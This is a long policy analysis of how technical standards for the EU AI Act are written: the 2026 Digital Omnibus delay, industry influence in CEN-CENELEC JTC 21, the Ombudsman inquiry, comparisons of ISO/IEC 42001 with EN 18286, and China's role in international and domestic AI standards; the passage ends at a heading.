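The high-risk duties for Annex III uses were due to start on 2 August 2026. The European Union postponed them through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The regulation is dated 8 July 2026, appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July, six days before the original start date.

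| High-risk systems | Original start | New start |
|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, credit scoring, education and law enforcement | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products under EU safety laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices, toys and lifts | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

In the recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at the front of the law, the legislators blame the delay on both late standards and member states that were slow to appoint authorities and organise conformity assessment, the check that a product meets the law. The Act would therefore not have worked on time even if the standards had been ready.

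The Commission first proposed to tie the start of the duties to the availability of standards or other support. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that the legislators chose fixed dates instead, and that companies should not plan on a further extension. Fixed dates protect the public better because, under the Commission's version, a committee that failed to agree could have delayed the law, and some of its members work for firms that the law will bind. Fixed dates can still be postponed, however, as the original date of 2 August 2026 was.

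The Omnibus also requires the Commission to ask the standards bodies for further texts that help manufacturers comply with the AI Act and the product safety laws together. These should build on the AI standards that the Commission has already cited, so delays in the first set are likely to delay the second. Makers of medical devices and lifts may have the same complaint about missing standards as August 2028 approaches.

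### Whether delay lowers protection

The postponement lowers protection for sixteen months compared with the law Parliament had already passed. An applicant whom a hiring tool wrongly screens out in March 2027 can still rely on discrimination and data protection law, but not on the high-risk rules that should have applied by then. The legislators wrote in the recitals that the changes should not reduce the level of protection the Act seeks to achieve, and in the long run that may prove right.

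The gap will last longer for some tools, because systems already on the market when the duties begin are exempt until their design changes significantly. The exemption applies to a type and model, so selling one unit before the deadline exempts all later units of the same design. The high-risk rules start to apply to hiring tools on 2 December 2027, but a tool that goes on sale the day before can stay exempt for as long as its maker doesn't significantly change the design.

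The original Act already exempted existing systems until they are significantly changed. The postponement gives firms sixteen more months to qualify, and a reason to avoid significant changes afterwards, even good ones. Most AI products change often, so many exemptions may be short, though this depends on what regulators count as significant. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

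Supporters of the delay reply that firms cannot meet their duties without usable standards. A provider that reads only the Act cannot tell how much remaining risk a regulator will accept. A regulator in Lisbon might approve a bias test that one in Helsinki rejects. Large companies can pay lawyers to work out a defensible answer, while a seller with a dozen staff may withdraw its product or produce paperwork that protects nobody. Also, if the rules had applied on time, some countries would have had no authority to enforce them.

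This is a good argument for some delay, but it does not show that compliance was impossible, since firms do not have to use a harmonised standard. The EU's general data protection law took effect in 2018 without harmonised standards, and firms had to work out what its broad duties meant.

The legislators also postponed duties whose standard was almost ready. CEN and CENELEC adopted EN 18286 four days after the date on the Omnibus, and the Commission cited it three months later. Firms that follow it are now presumed to comply with Article 17, although that article will not bind anyone until December 2027. A practical reason for keeping the duties together is that the quality system Article 17 requires has to include risk management, and the standard for that is unfinished. But a seller could already write procedures for reporting serious incidents and keeping records, and the legislators could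 have required those parts first.

Whether the delay was worthwhile depends largely on the resulting standards. If they are precise enough for regulators to enforce, applicants in 2028 may be better off than they would have been under vague duties that began on time. The public will have gained little from the sixteen-month wait if the standards mostly let providers choose their own limits.

### Common specifications and the proposed new regulation

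Article 41 of the AI Act lets the Commission adopt common specifications, its own technical requirements, if the standards bodies miss their deadline or deliver inadequate work. A firm that follows these specifications gets the same presumption of conformity as one that follows harmonised standards.

The Commission has been reluctant to use this power. In February 2026 it told the Ombudsman that it was not planning any common specifications, though it might issue guidance to fill the gaps. It said it would reconsider if the finished standards proved unsatisfactory. Five months later, the recitals of the Omnibus cited the late availability of common specifications as one reason for the postponement.

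The Commission says it leaves the drafting of standards to committees because their texts reflect current technical practice and a consensus among industry and other groups. It probably also lacks the staff to write the standards itself. A dozen officials can review a set of drafts, but writing rules on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity for every high-risk use is a much bigger job.

Others object to common specifications on principle. KAN, a German body that represents occupational safety interests in standardisation, complains in *Omnibus packages* that the Commission could adopt them without clear criteria or a properly regulated procedure. It fears that they would bypass the participation rights that standards bodies offer, and wants a systematic role for groups such as trade unions and consumer organisations. Sweden's National Board of Trade (Kommerskollegium) warns in *Common Specifications*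 that copying international standards into the specifications may lead to a copyright dispute between the Commission and the bodies that sell them, while leaving them out will make European rules diverge from those of other countries.

KAN's complaint is fair, but the procedure can be fixed. A common specification has one clear advantage over a committee draft because a public authority is responsible for its contents. Representatives of the member states also vote on it, although the European Parliament does not.

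In October 2026 the Commission proposed a new Standardisation Regulation to replace the 2012 law that governs requests, citations and objections for all harmonised standards. In its call for views on the reform, the European Commission (2025) said it aimed to make the process faster and more responsive, and listed delays in standard-setting among the key barriers in the single market. At a hearing held by the EU's advisory committee of employers, unions and other groups, the head of the Commission's standards policy unit presented the revision as a core part of the Commission's competitiveness plan (EESC, *Revision of the EU Standardisation Framework*, 2026). The hearing also covered wider participation, which may slow the process because consumer groups and unions need time to read drafts and respond.

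The dispute over the Commission's powers is mainly about common specifications. KAN wants one set of binding rules for them across all product laws and suggested putting it in the new regulation. That would make the power more predictable. It could also make the Commission more willing to use it. A standards committee that expects the Commission to step in has a stronger reason to finish on time.

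The proposed regulation will probably come too late to help the current draft AI standards. Parliament and the Council still have to negotiate and adopt it, and the high-risk duties begin in December 2027. Kommerskollegium reports that even the Commission does not expect the reform to solve the system's immediate difficulties.

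## Who takes part in writing the European standards

JTC 21 will write the remaining standards for the AI Act under its current rules, which do not let companies or campaign groups join directly. Suppose the maker of the CV-ranking tool is French and wants one of its engineers on the committee. The company first joins AFNOR, the French standards body, and pays a membership fee. The engineer then joins AFNOR's "mirror committee" for AI, which follows JTC 21's work and agrees the French position on it. AFNOR can then appoint the engineer to one of JTC 21's five working groups, which draft the standards.

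Employers pay for their experts' time. *Bias baked in*, a January 2025 investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, reports that experts also typically cover their own travel and hotels. In a working group, experts speak for themselves and their employers, not for their countries, and settle the text by consensus. National delegations vote, and each must follow the position its mirror committee agreed. A firm can therefore influence a standard both during drafting and in the committee that decides how its country votes.

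A multinational can join the standards body of every country where it has a branch. One anonymous expert described a meeting where people from seven countries made much the same point, and all turned out to have the same line manager. That is one person's story, but Camille Dornier, who followed JTC 21 for the European consumer organisation BEUC, said on the record that she had seen experts from different countries defend each other's comments while working for the same company. Speakers at JTC 21 meetings give only a name and a country, so a newcomer could easily mistake one company's view for broad agreement.

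The Commission had tried to avoid this by leaving ETSI, the third European standards body, out of its request for AI standards. Companies join ETSI directly, and the Commission reportedly thought that American and Chinese companies had become dominant there. Making companies go through national bodies limits a firm with offices in ten countries much less than a firm with one office.

### What the publicly funded organisations may do

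The EU's 2012 regulation on standardisation gives small businesses, consumers, environmental groups and workers a right to representation. The EU funds one organisation for each, and officials call them "Annex III organisations" after the annex that sets the criteria. The figures below, which the European Commission gave the Ombudsman, are annual averages for all standards work, including toys and lifts as well as AI.

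| Organisation | Whom it represents | EU grants per year | Part in JTC 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Business Standards (SBS) | Small and medium-sized firms | €1.65 million | Leads the working group on risk and quality management |
| ANEC | Consumers | €1.37 million | Has experts in every working group |
| ECOS | Environmental groups | €833,000 | Mostly monitors the work |
| European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) | Workers | €366,000 | Leads the task group on inclusiveness |

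These organisations can attend meetings, propose wording, comment on drafts and lead groups, but they cannot vote. The Commission considered giving them votes when it prepared the 2012 regulation, but the idea did not become law.

Leading a working group may give an organisation more influence than a vote. SBS convenes the group that wrote EN 18286 and is now drafting the risk management standard, and the convenor decides when a group has reached consensus. But SBS represents businesses, some of which will have to follow these standards, and it receives 39% of the €4.2 million. Small firms may side with consumer groups against the largest technology companies on some questions, but they probably have more in common with those companies on how much testing the law should require.

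The trade unions' grant of €366,000 is small for the work involved. If an expert costs €100,000 a year including travel, it pays for fewer than four people to cover every standard that affects workers. Natalia Giorgi of ETUC told Corporate Europe Observatory that attending the meetings and consolidating everyone's feedback is a full-time job. The Commission says EU funding offsets most of the costs these organisations face. But those are the costs of their current work, and they might do much more with a large company's budget.

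Other non-profits take part by different routes. ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reports that about 200 people from 22 European countries registered for the committee's November 2025 meeting in Copenhagen. They included people from Equinet, a network of equality bodies, and the 5Rights Foundation, which works on children's rights online. SaferAI, another non-profit, sent people as members of national delegations. One non-profit's representative said it took nine months to gain access to documents. Anyone in a member country can comment at the public enquiry without joining anything, but by then the experts have settled most of the text.

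### Two counts of the same committee

CEN and CENELEC do not publish a list of JTC 21's members, so Corporate Europe Observatory searched LinkedIn for people who said they worked on the committee, or whom other people's posts described as involved, and added a few from sources such as conference pages. It found 143 people. Of these, 54 worked for companies and 24 for consultancies, together 55% of the sample. Another 23 came from universities and think tanks, and 13 (9%) from civil society. More than half of the company representatives worked for European firms, most of which had only one person in the sample. Microsoft and IBM had four each, as did Huawei, the only Chinese company.

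The Commission cites a different count, from a questionnaire that the committee's own task group on inclusiveness sent to members in March 2025. The responses showed that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. Two months earlier, the Commission had told Corporate Europe Observatory that industry was still the majority.

The two counts may be consistent. If the 24 consultants in the LinkedIn sample count as independents, the company share falls from 55% to 38% and everyone else makes up 62%. The Commission did not say how the questionnaire classified consultants. The classification matters because a self-employed consultant might be working for a consumer group, for Amazon or for no client. Consultants do not have to declare their clients publicly, and some of Corporate Europe Observatory's sources suggested that large companies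 pay them to sit on national committees in countries where the companies have no office.

Each method has its own bias too. Some kinds of member seem more likely than others to mention JTC 21 online, because a consultant who sells advice on the AI Act has a commercial reason to advertise a seat on the committee that a civil servant lacks. Corporate Europe Observatory saw no reason to expect such a difference. Its sample was also incomplete, since the Commission put the number of experts at more than 200. People who care about inclusiveness were probably more willing to answer the questionnaire, and the Commission gave no response rate.

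Even a perfect headcount would be weak evidence of influence, because members put in different amounts of time. If a committee had 45 company experts who each worked eight hours a week on the standards and 55 other members who each worked two, the companies would have a minority of the seats but 77% of the hours. The questionnaire covered time commitments, but CEN and CENELEC keep the results on a platform that requires a login. An officer on one national AI committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that about twenty people there keep track of the work and at most five write the standards.

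The national committees deserve more attention than either count, because they decide the votes and a few publish their membership. Industry holds more than half the seats on the French committee, and civil society holds 4%. In the Netherlands, 30 of the 52 listed members come from industry. Two of the 89 members of the British committee come from civil society. Microsoft employees regularly head at least three national delegations, including Ireland's. They must keep to the position agreed at home, but a delegation head with time to prepare usually has some influence over it.

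### What happened to the wording

Outsiders cannot easily find out whether companies got unwelcome requirements removed, because JTC 21's rules keep working documents inside the committee until the public enquiry. They know of only a few disputes over the text, mostly from what participants have told Corporate Europe Observatory.

The best-documented case is the dispute over ISO/IEC 42001, the international management standard that the Commission rejected. According to an expert who sat on both the European and the international committee, large American technology companies pushed hard for Europe to adopt it as the quality management standard for the AI Act. A Microsoft employee had edited the international text and was also JTC 21's editor for the work item. The companies lost, and JTC 21 wrote EN 18286 instead. CEN and CENELEC still put ISO/IEC 42001 to public enquiry as an ordinary European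 standard, which would not give firms a presumption of conformity with the AI Act.

The dispute delayed the work by more than a year. Some people involved suspected that the companies wanted the delay because they preferred to keep the work at the international level. Commission officials told the Copenhagen meeting that the delays to the standards came largely from a shortage of technical expertise. Both explanations could be true, and nobody has published evidence that would distinguish between them.

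Companies also seem to have lost an argument about how to define "risk". The international standards treat risk as something an organisation faces, which can include the risk of missing an opportunity, while the European draft on risk management is based on harms. Under the international definition, the seller of a hiring tool could have weighed unfair rejections against its own lost profit. The same expert said nobody on the international committee had challenged that definition until it came up in JTC 21.

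In both disputes, the companies' preferred text plainly conflicted with the AI Act, which gave their opponents a strong argument. The Act provides much less guidance on how much risk is acceptable. The European draft lets providers set their own criteria for this, which companies would presumably want, but no public record shows who asked for it or whether anyone objected.

According to ETUC, the working group took contributions towards a catalogue of risks out of the draft risk management standard, with the stated aim of finishing it sooner, and planned to take them up in 2026 as a separate project. Until the catalogue exists, a regulator cannot use it to argue that a provider overlooked an obvious hazard.

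The Commission has also influenced a draft, although it has no vote. After it reviewed the working draft on cybersecurity and found that the text would not qualify as a harmonised standard, the drafting team began a comprehensive rewrite. The Commission has since said that it will assess each requested standard before public enquiry, when changes are still fairly easy to make.

Much of the influence on a standard probably comes before there is a draft to argue about. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, who took part in standard-setting for years, explained that a draft often begins with an open call for contributions. A company that already has an internal policy on the subject submits it, and the other participants then edit that text. More than a third of the standards that JTC 21 had under way closely resembled international ones. Company employees had edited six of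 the seven international standards with a named editor. This fits Büthe and Mattli's survey, in which firms credited their successes mainly to getting involved early.

### Whether court rulings on standards reach the drafts

The case for opening up the committee rests mainly on two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice. In the first, *James Elliott Construction* (2016), a builder sued its supplier of crushed stone after a youth centre it had built in Dublin cracked. The stone contained pyrite, a mineral that swells. The Irish Supreme Court asked whether the EU court could interpret the European standard for such stone. The EU court held that it could, because a harmonised standard forms part of EU law even though a private body wrote it. It also said that the Commission must subject the drafting to "detailed monitoring".

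Two non-profit groups asked the Commission for copies of four harmonised standards, on toys and on nickel in products that touch the skin. The Commission refused, citing the standards bodies' commercial interests. In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), the court overruled the Commission, holding that people have an overriding interest in being able to read the law.

Corporate Europe Observatory argues that the public should also be able to see how the standards are written, including the minutes and who employs the experts. The Commission answers that a standard becomes part of EU law only when it is cited in the Official Journal. It says that drafts, agendas and minutes have no legal effect, so the 2024 judgment does not cover them. It also says it must refuse to release them because doing so would harm CEN and CENELEC commercially.

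The Commission is probably right that the court's 2024 ruling does not cover minutes, because the reasoning depended on the legal effects of finished standards, and minutes have none. But draft laws have no legal effect either, and the EU's General Court ruled in 2018 that the European Parliament had been wrong to withhold documents from negotiations on a draft law. Standards are not formally legislation, so the 2018 ruling does not settle the matter, but it makes it harder to argue that the public's interest begins only when a text takes effect. The European Ombudsman regards the question as open. She wrote in *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026) that the court took no position in 2024 on agendas, minutes or lists of participants.

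By the Commission's own reasoning, EN 18286 has been part of EU law since October 2026, so the Commission must disclose it on request. A reader could then find every change by comparing it with the enquiry draft, but the comments that led to those changes and the names of the commenters remain confidential.

### The complaint to the Ombudsman

Corporate Europe Observatory first questioned the Commission in December 2024. The European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) calls transparency a key principle of standards work and says it is part of the code of conduct, which participants hear about at the start of each meeting. Under the same code, participants who use what they heard in a meeting must not reveal who else attended or whom those people work for.

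In May 2025 the group asked for the experts' affiliations and for the agendas and minutes of the working group that handles risk and quality management. The Commission replied in August that it did not hold them. CEN and the international body ISO own the platform that stores the documents. Five officials from the Commission's AI Office unit can log in to JTC 21's folders there, but the platform shows only which national body appointed each expert. So the Commission may well not have known whom the experts writing its standards worked for.

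The group had already complained to the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, in July. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants name their clients, release minutes and working documents, and improve the balance of interests. Anjinho opened case 1974/2025/MIK on 26 September 2025 with thirteen questions, set out in *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*. She also asked to inspect a list of members and their employers. The Commission had told the group that it was not responsible for what the standards bodies produce or how they produce it, and Anjinho found this difficult to reconcile with the case law.

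In its reply of February 2026, the Commission partly conceded that point, accepting responsibility for detailed monitoring and for checking the finished standards. But it declined to apply the rules for its own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. It said such a rule would exclude companies that make AI systems. That is a fair reason not to ban conflicts of interest, but a weak reason not to disclose them. The Commission could ask for a table of participants' employers that leaves out the participants' names, which would avoid most of the privacy problem and reveal nothing that CEN or CENELEC sells.

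By April 2026 Anjinho, the European Ombudsman, was largely satisfied about monitoring but not about transparency, and she asked for a meeting on what legal tools the Commission had to demand more transparency. Her decision of 25 November found no maladministration. She credited the Commission with going beyond its review of finished standards by taking concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable and working to involve civil society more. She also made a series of suggestions and encouraged the Commission to use its available means to get the standards bodies to open their procedures. Her office announced the outcome two days later under the headline *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), which leaves out the finding in the Commission's favour.

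The decision clears only the Commission. CEN and CENELEC are private bodies outside the Ombudsman's remit, so she could not have found maladministration by JTC 21, however unbalanced it was. Her suggestions do not bind the Commission. The Commission has some leverage over the standards bodies because it writes the standardisation requests and helps to fund them. Under the current AI request, they must already report every six months on how they have involved small firms and civil society. A future request could require them to publish those reports, with a breakdown of members by employer and of hours by type of member.

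### The case for leaving industry in the lead

Companies know how their systems fail, and few other people have tested a hiring model on millions of CVs. They are also the main users of the standards, which protect nobody if engineers cannot apply them. The Commission makes both points. Companies also pay for their own experts, while a committee of public employees would need a budget that no government has offered. If a shortage of expertise caused most of the delay, removing company engineers would have made the delay longer.

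Industry also wants the Commission to interfere less with what the committees agree. *Assessing merits and bottlenecks in Europe's standardisation system* (2024), a paper by the technology lobby group DIGITALEUROPE, argues that the Commission should check a standard against its original request and not apply subjective criteria that contradict the committees' consensus. At least two of JTC 21's experts also work for DIGITALEUROPE, according to Corporate Europe Observatory. Companies do need to know in advance what the Commission will accept. But if most of the people who reached the consensus work for companies that the law will bind, the Commission's check should be more than a formality, because it is the main protection for everyone else.

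The argument from expertise is strong when a standard specifies how to measure something, but weak when it sets an acceptable limit. An engineer can say how to compare a tool's shortlisting rates for men and women and how many CVs the test needs. This knowledge does not qualify anyone to decide that a ratio of 80% is fair enough. Sebastian Hallensleben, who chaired JTC 21 at the time of the investigation, said that many participants prefer standards based on best practice to enforceable requirements. Their technical knowledge gives no extra weight to this preference about how strictly the law should bind them.

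Giorgi similarly sees some advantage in leaving technical details to standards bodies, but not decisions about fundamental rights. JTC 21 could write the test methods, and a public authority could set the limits after an open consultation. The Commission could already set such limits through common specifications. The two tasks would overlap, however, because the choice of test partly determines who passes. A hiring tool can shortlist men and women at equal rates and still reject a larger share of qualified women than of qualified men, so whoever chooses the measure also decides part of what counts as fair. The public authority would therefore need its own engineers and would have to involve them before JTC 21 settled on a test.

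## The ISO and IEC committee on AI and China's role in it

ISO/IEC 42001 and most of the other international texts that JTC 21 borrows come from SC 42, the AI subcommittee that ISO and IEC created in 2017. It is part of JTC 1, their joint committee on information technology. SC 42's members are national standards bodies, and each country has one vote, so China's vote counts as much as Luxembourg's. Five working groups draft the texts, according to ZDNet Korea's *한국 제안 AI데이터 품질평가 세계기구서 채택*. They cover foundations, data, trustworthiness, applications and computational methods.

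More than 35 national bodies and 250 experts took part in the committee's April 2026 meeting in Singapore, as IDM's *Singapore pushes global GenAI testing benchmark* (2026) reports. Singapore had proposed a standard for testing generative AI, ISO/IEC 42119-8. It covers benchmarks and red teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. Such a proposal usually takes several years to pass through the stages below.

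| Stage | What happens | What it takes to move on |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | A member suggests a new standard | Two-thirds of the members voting agree, and at least five offer experts |
| Working draft | Experts in a working group write the text | Consensus in the group |
| Committee draft | National bodies comment | Consensus in the committee |
| Draft international standard | National bodies vote and send technical comments | Two-thirds of the members voting are in favour, and no more than a quarter of all votes are against |
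| Final draft | National bodies vote yes or no; ISO and IEC can skip this stage if the text has not changed | The same majorities |

The limit on votes against gives a minority a veto. If 36 members vote, ten can stop a text that the other 26 support. More than ten European countries belong to SC 42, so they can block a text whenever they agree, while China needs allies to pass or block one.

### How the texts reach Europe

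Two agreements govern how an international standard becomes a European one. The Vienna Agreement of 1991 links ISO with CEN, and the Frankfurt Agreement of 2016 links IEC with CENELEC. The European bodies can adopt a published international standard as it stands, or one side can lead the drafting of a new text while both vote on it in parallel. One of the tasks CEN-CENELEC give JTC 21 is to find and adopt SC 42's standards, whether finished or not.

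Once CEN or CENELEC adopts a text, the national bodies in their 34 member countries must withdraw any conflicting national standard. Some of these bodies may never have sent an expert to the working group that wrote the text. But neither agreement gives a text any force under the AI Act. It has that force only if the Commission cites it in the Official Journal.

### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate shows

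SC 42's best-known standard, ISO/IEC 42001, appeared in December 2023. It sets requirements for an "AI management system", meaning the policies, roles and procedures an organisation uses to control its AI. Any organisation that develops, sells or uses AI can apply the standard.

To get a certificate, the seller of the CV-ranking tool first decides which parts of its business the management system will cover. It then writes an AI policy, sets criteria for acceptable risk, assesses its risks and chooses controls to reduce them. In a "statement of applicability", it must explain why it has included or left out each of the reference controls in the standard's annex. Managers approve the risk that remains. An outside auditor checks that the company has done all this, and a certification body issues the certificate. SK Telecom, a South Korean phone company, had a certificate within five months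 of the standard's publication.

The certificate shows that the company has a working management system within the stated scope, but not that anyone outside the company has tested the ranking tool. If the company decides that shortlisting women at 70% of the rate for men is acceptable, records its reasons and breaks no law, an auditor can find the management system in order. If the company has certified only the division that makes its payroll chatbot, the certificate does not cover the ranking tool.

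A certificate still has some value to a buyer, because it means that somebody at the company is responsible for the tool's risks and that the company keeps records the buyer can ask for.

### Whether the global text was weaker

According to Smith, the European Commission's AI Office indicated in May 2024 that ISO/IEC 42001 did not fully align with the AI Act. The Commission later judged the standard unsuitable for Article 17 of the Act. It found "foundational differences" in how the two texts understood risk and in the purpose of their management systems.

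The wording of the two standards largely supports this. The table compares CEN-CENELEC's *prEN ISO/IEC 42001* (2025), which reproduces the international text, with the October 2025 draft of EN 18286 on the website of ELOT, the Greek standards body. The final version of EN 18286 may differ in places.

| Point | ISO/IEC 42001 | Draft EN 18286 |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning of risk | "Effect of uncertainty", whether good or bad (3.7) | Probability and severity of harm, including interference with fundamental rights (3.4.3, 3.4.5) |
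| Aim | To help the organisation handle AI responsibly "in pursuing its objectives" (1) | To protect health, safety and fundamental rights (4.1) |
| Demands from outside | The organisation determines which ones its system will address (4.2) | The provider must identify the legal requirements and plan how to meet them (4.2, 4.4) |
| Safeguards | The organisation may leave out reference controls if it gives reasons (6.1.3) | Where it relies on its own methods, the provider must prove that it meets each essential requirement (4.4.3) |
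| Serious incidents | No fixed deadline for telling a regulator | Report within 2, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm (9.5) |

The difference in aims affects which problems a company looks for. Under clause 6.1.2 of ISO/IEC 42001, a company identifies risks that help or hinder its own AI objectives. If the seller's objective is to halve the time its customers spend on hiring, a slow tool is a risk, but unfair rejections may not be unless the seller has also made fairness an objective. Under the European draft, unfair rejections are a possible harm whatever the seller's objectives are.

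ISO/IEC 42001 does, however, require a company that has identified a risk to assess the consequences for individuals and societies as well as for itself. A note also lets the company choose a definition of risk based on harm, and its AI policy must include a commitment to meet applicable requirements. A conscientious company could probably satisfy both standards with one system. The international standard was weaker in the sense that a less conscientious company could satisfy it while doing much less for applicants.

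The European draft also has gaps. Clause 8.4 requires test plans with limits for acceptable results, but the provider chooses the limits. The draft recommends consulting the people a system affects but does not require it. It applies only to providers, while ISO/IEC 42001 also covers organisations that use AI, such as the employer in Lyon.

Adopting the international text for Article 17 would have been downward harmonisation. This did not happen because the Commission had a law to compare the text with and the power to refuse it. JTC 21 then used parts of ISO/IEC 42001 as a base. According to notes in the draft, the clauses on management responsibility, quality policy and objectives are modified versions of the international ones, and the clause on documenting failures is identical.

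It would be unfair to blame the weakness on lobbying alone. SC 42 published its standard half a year before the EU adopted the AI Act, and wrote it for countries with very different laws. A standard meant for China and the United States as well as the EU can hardly rely on the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. Strict requirements may be missing because the members share no law to base them on, even if no country vetoed them.

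### The case for using international standards anyway

Bisconti and Galisai argue that European standards should import or cite global clauses wherever possible rather than rewrite them. A company that sells in Europe and Japan then faces fewer conflicting requirements, and suppliers can release compliance tools sooner. Where EU law imposes duties that have no global counterpart, they want precise European text instead. World trade law also pushes governments towards international standards.

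Even the partial borrowing in EN 18286 saves companies work. The law firm CMS notes in *The first draft AI Act standard for public consultation* that the draft has tables matching its clauses to ISO/IEC 42001 and to ISO 9001, the general quality management standard. CMS expects most organisations to be able to adapt their existing systems rather than rebuild them.

The argument for borrowing is strongest for standards on recording and measurement, because countries that disagree about how much bias is tolerable can still agree on what a log entry should contain. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) lists two international drafts among the supporting texts for the AI Act, one on logging and one on evaluating language software. Borrowing a definition of risk is more dangerous, because every later judgement about what is acceptable depends on it.

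It can also confuse buyers. A European edition of ISO/IEC 42001 would have "EN" in its name, as EN 18286 does, and a customer could easily assume that both help prove compliance with the AI Act.

### The Chinese-led standard that Europe adopted

China's State Administration for Market Regulation held a press conference on AI standards on 24 November 2026. Reporting on it, the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa wrote that the European Union had adopted a Chinese-led international standard on data quality as an important technical basis for assessing conformity with European requirements. The technology site ITHome, relaying Chinese state television, identified the standard as ISO/IEC 5259-4:2024 and called it an important technical reference for more than 30 European countries (*中国牵头制定，人工智能训练数据质量国际标准成 30 余个欧洲国家重要技术参考*).

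Like most SC 42 texts, ISO/IEC 5259-4 is a process standard. It describes how to manage the data that developers use to train and evaluate AI. For example, the seller of a CV-ranking tool would decide what data it needs, collect and label it, check its quality, correct the faults and eventually dispose of it. If recruiters had labelled past applicants as good or bad hires, the seller would check whether the labels were consistent.

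Europe did adopt the standard, but the adoption was already eighteen months old. ISO and IEC published the standard in July 2024. CEN-CENELEC's *prEN ISO/IEC 5259-4* (2025), a consultation page from the Lithuanian standards body, records a public enquiry from 31 January to 3 April 2025 that drew no comments. CEN approved the text without modification on 18 May 2025, according to iTeh Standards. The "more than 30 countries" are presumably the 34 whose national bodies must copy every European standard, so they did not each decide that the Chinese-led text was the best available. The European Union did not adopt it either, since CEN is a private association.

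The adoption has no legal effect under the AI Act, because the European Commission has not cited the standard. In February 2026, nine months after CEN approved it, the Commission told the Ombudsman that it had not yet cited any standard for the Act. The foreword to the European edition of ISO/IEC 5259-4 does not mention the Act or a request from the Commission, whereas the draft of EN 18286 mentions both. In July 2026, CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) called EN 18286 the first standard in support of the Act. JTC 21 is writing separate standards on datasets and bias for the Act's data rules.

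A company can still use ISO/IEC 5259-4 as evidence, because the draft of EN 18286 lets providers rely on "other standards" if they justify the choice and prove that they meet the legal requirement. It is therefore fair to call the standard a "technical reference", but a regulator need not accept it as proof of compliance.

Its influence could also be indirect. The draft of EN 18286 requires documented processes for data requirements, planning, preparation and decommissioning, and ISO/IEC 5259-4 has stages with the same names. But the draft does not cite ISO/IEC 5259-4, and the terms are common in international standards on AI data, so the overlap does not prove copying.

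TC609, a national committee on data standards under China's National Data Administration, cannot have written ISO/IEC 5259-4, although ITHome credits it with the standard. China founded the committee in October 2024, three months after ISO and IEC published the standard. SESEC's *SAC/TC609 Sets Four Strategic Priorities for 2026 Data Standardization* (2026) reports that the head of the National Data Administration praised the committee's expanding international reach in May 2026. China's government is not the only one to link such standards to European law. South Korea led Part 1 of the same series, and its science ministry said in 2024 that it expected the text to help with the EU AI Act.

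### How much China leads

The regulator says that China has led the development of 78 international AI standards, according to Global Times' *China leads development of 78 international standards on AI*. Of these, 29 are general and 49 are for particular uses, such as smart cities and manufacturing. The 78 seem to include standards still in preparation, and "leading" can mean anything from writing most of a text to supplying the project's editor. ITHome reports that nearly 400 Chinese experts are registered with the relevant ISO bodies.

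24 Chasa reports that China has published translations of 15 national AI standards, including into English and Lao, and will adapt another 78 national standards for international use. Since 29 and 49 add up to 78, the newspaper probably mistook the count of international standards for a plan to adapt national ones.

The translations, though few, may matter because a ministry in Laos that can read a Chinese standard in its own language can copy it into national rules without waiting for SC 42 to vote.

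China's work on AI standards is part of a much larger effort. *Conversion rate of intl standards hits 88.9%* (Cheng, 2026) reports that China led 285 international standards published in 2025, in fields from new energy to traditional medicine. China has turned 88.9% of international standards into domestic ones, so the standards its experts help shape abroad often become rules for companies at home. 24 Chasa's *КМГ* adds that in 2026 China took on the chair and secretariat of 14 international technical committees. The fields it names include smart cities and artificial snow landscapes, but not AI.

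Americans hold more of the senior posts around SC 42. ANSI, the American member of ISO, took on the secretariat when the subcommittee began. Laura Lindsay of Microsoft will chair its parent committee, JTC 1, from 2027 to 2029.

### TC260 and China's safety framework

TC260, a national committee on cybersecurity standards, writes China's main domestic standards on AI safety. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, directs its work, and its members include companies, universities and state institutes. TC260 published its *AI Safety Governance Framework* in September 2024 and a second version a year later. The framework separates risks in the technology itself, such as poisoned training data, from risks in its use, such as fraud, and matches them with countermeasures. The second version puts more emphasis on loss of human control and on the use of AI to help make weapons.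 The framework is guidance, so companies are not legally required to follow it.

TC260's more detailed texts have greater practical force. Companies that offer generative AI to the public in China must generally pass a security assessment and register with the authorities. TC260's *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service* (2024), which became a national standard in 2025, describes what to test.

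The Chinese standard sets numerical thresholds, unlike the European standards. A provider must build a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 listed risks. It must test the model on at least 1,000 of them, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. The provider must also show that the model refuses at least 95% of a sample of questions that should be refused, and no more than 5% of a sample that should be answered. Under the draft of EN 18286, providers set their own thresholds, so one European provider could choose 99% and another 80%.

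The two texts apply to different systems, so they are not direct substitutes. The Chinese text is easier to enforce because an inspector can repeat the count. But the first group of its 31 risks is content that violates "core socialist values", including incitement to subvert state power. The list also includes discrimination by ethnicity, sex or age. A model could improve its score by refusing to criticise the government, and a higher threshold would then protect the state more than the user. A numerical threshold makes a standard stricter, but whether that counts as upward harmonisation depends on what the threshold measures.

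There is more agreement on catastrophic risks. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), a report for the China-based World Internet Conference, calls for developers to test for dangerous capabilities before release, set thresholds in advance and keep the ability to shut a system down. People from Huawei, Alibaba, BSI and the French non-profit SaferAI contributed to it. A common test for whether a model helps someone make a pathogen would probably be easier to negotiate than a common list of forbidden opinions.

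### Whether state backing steers the standards

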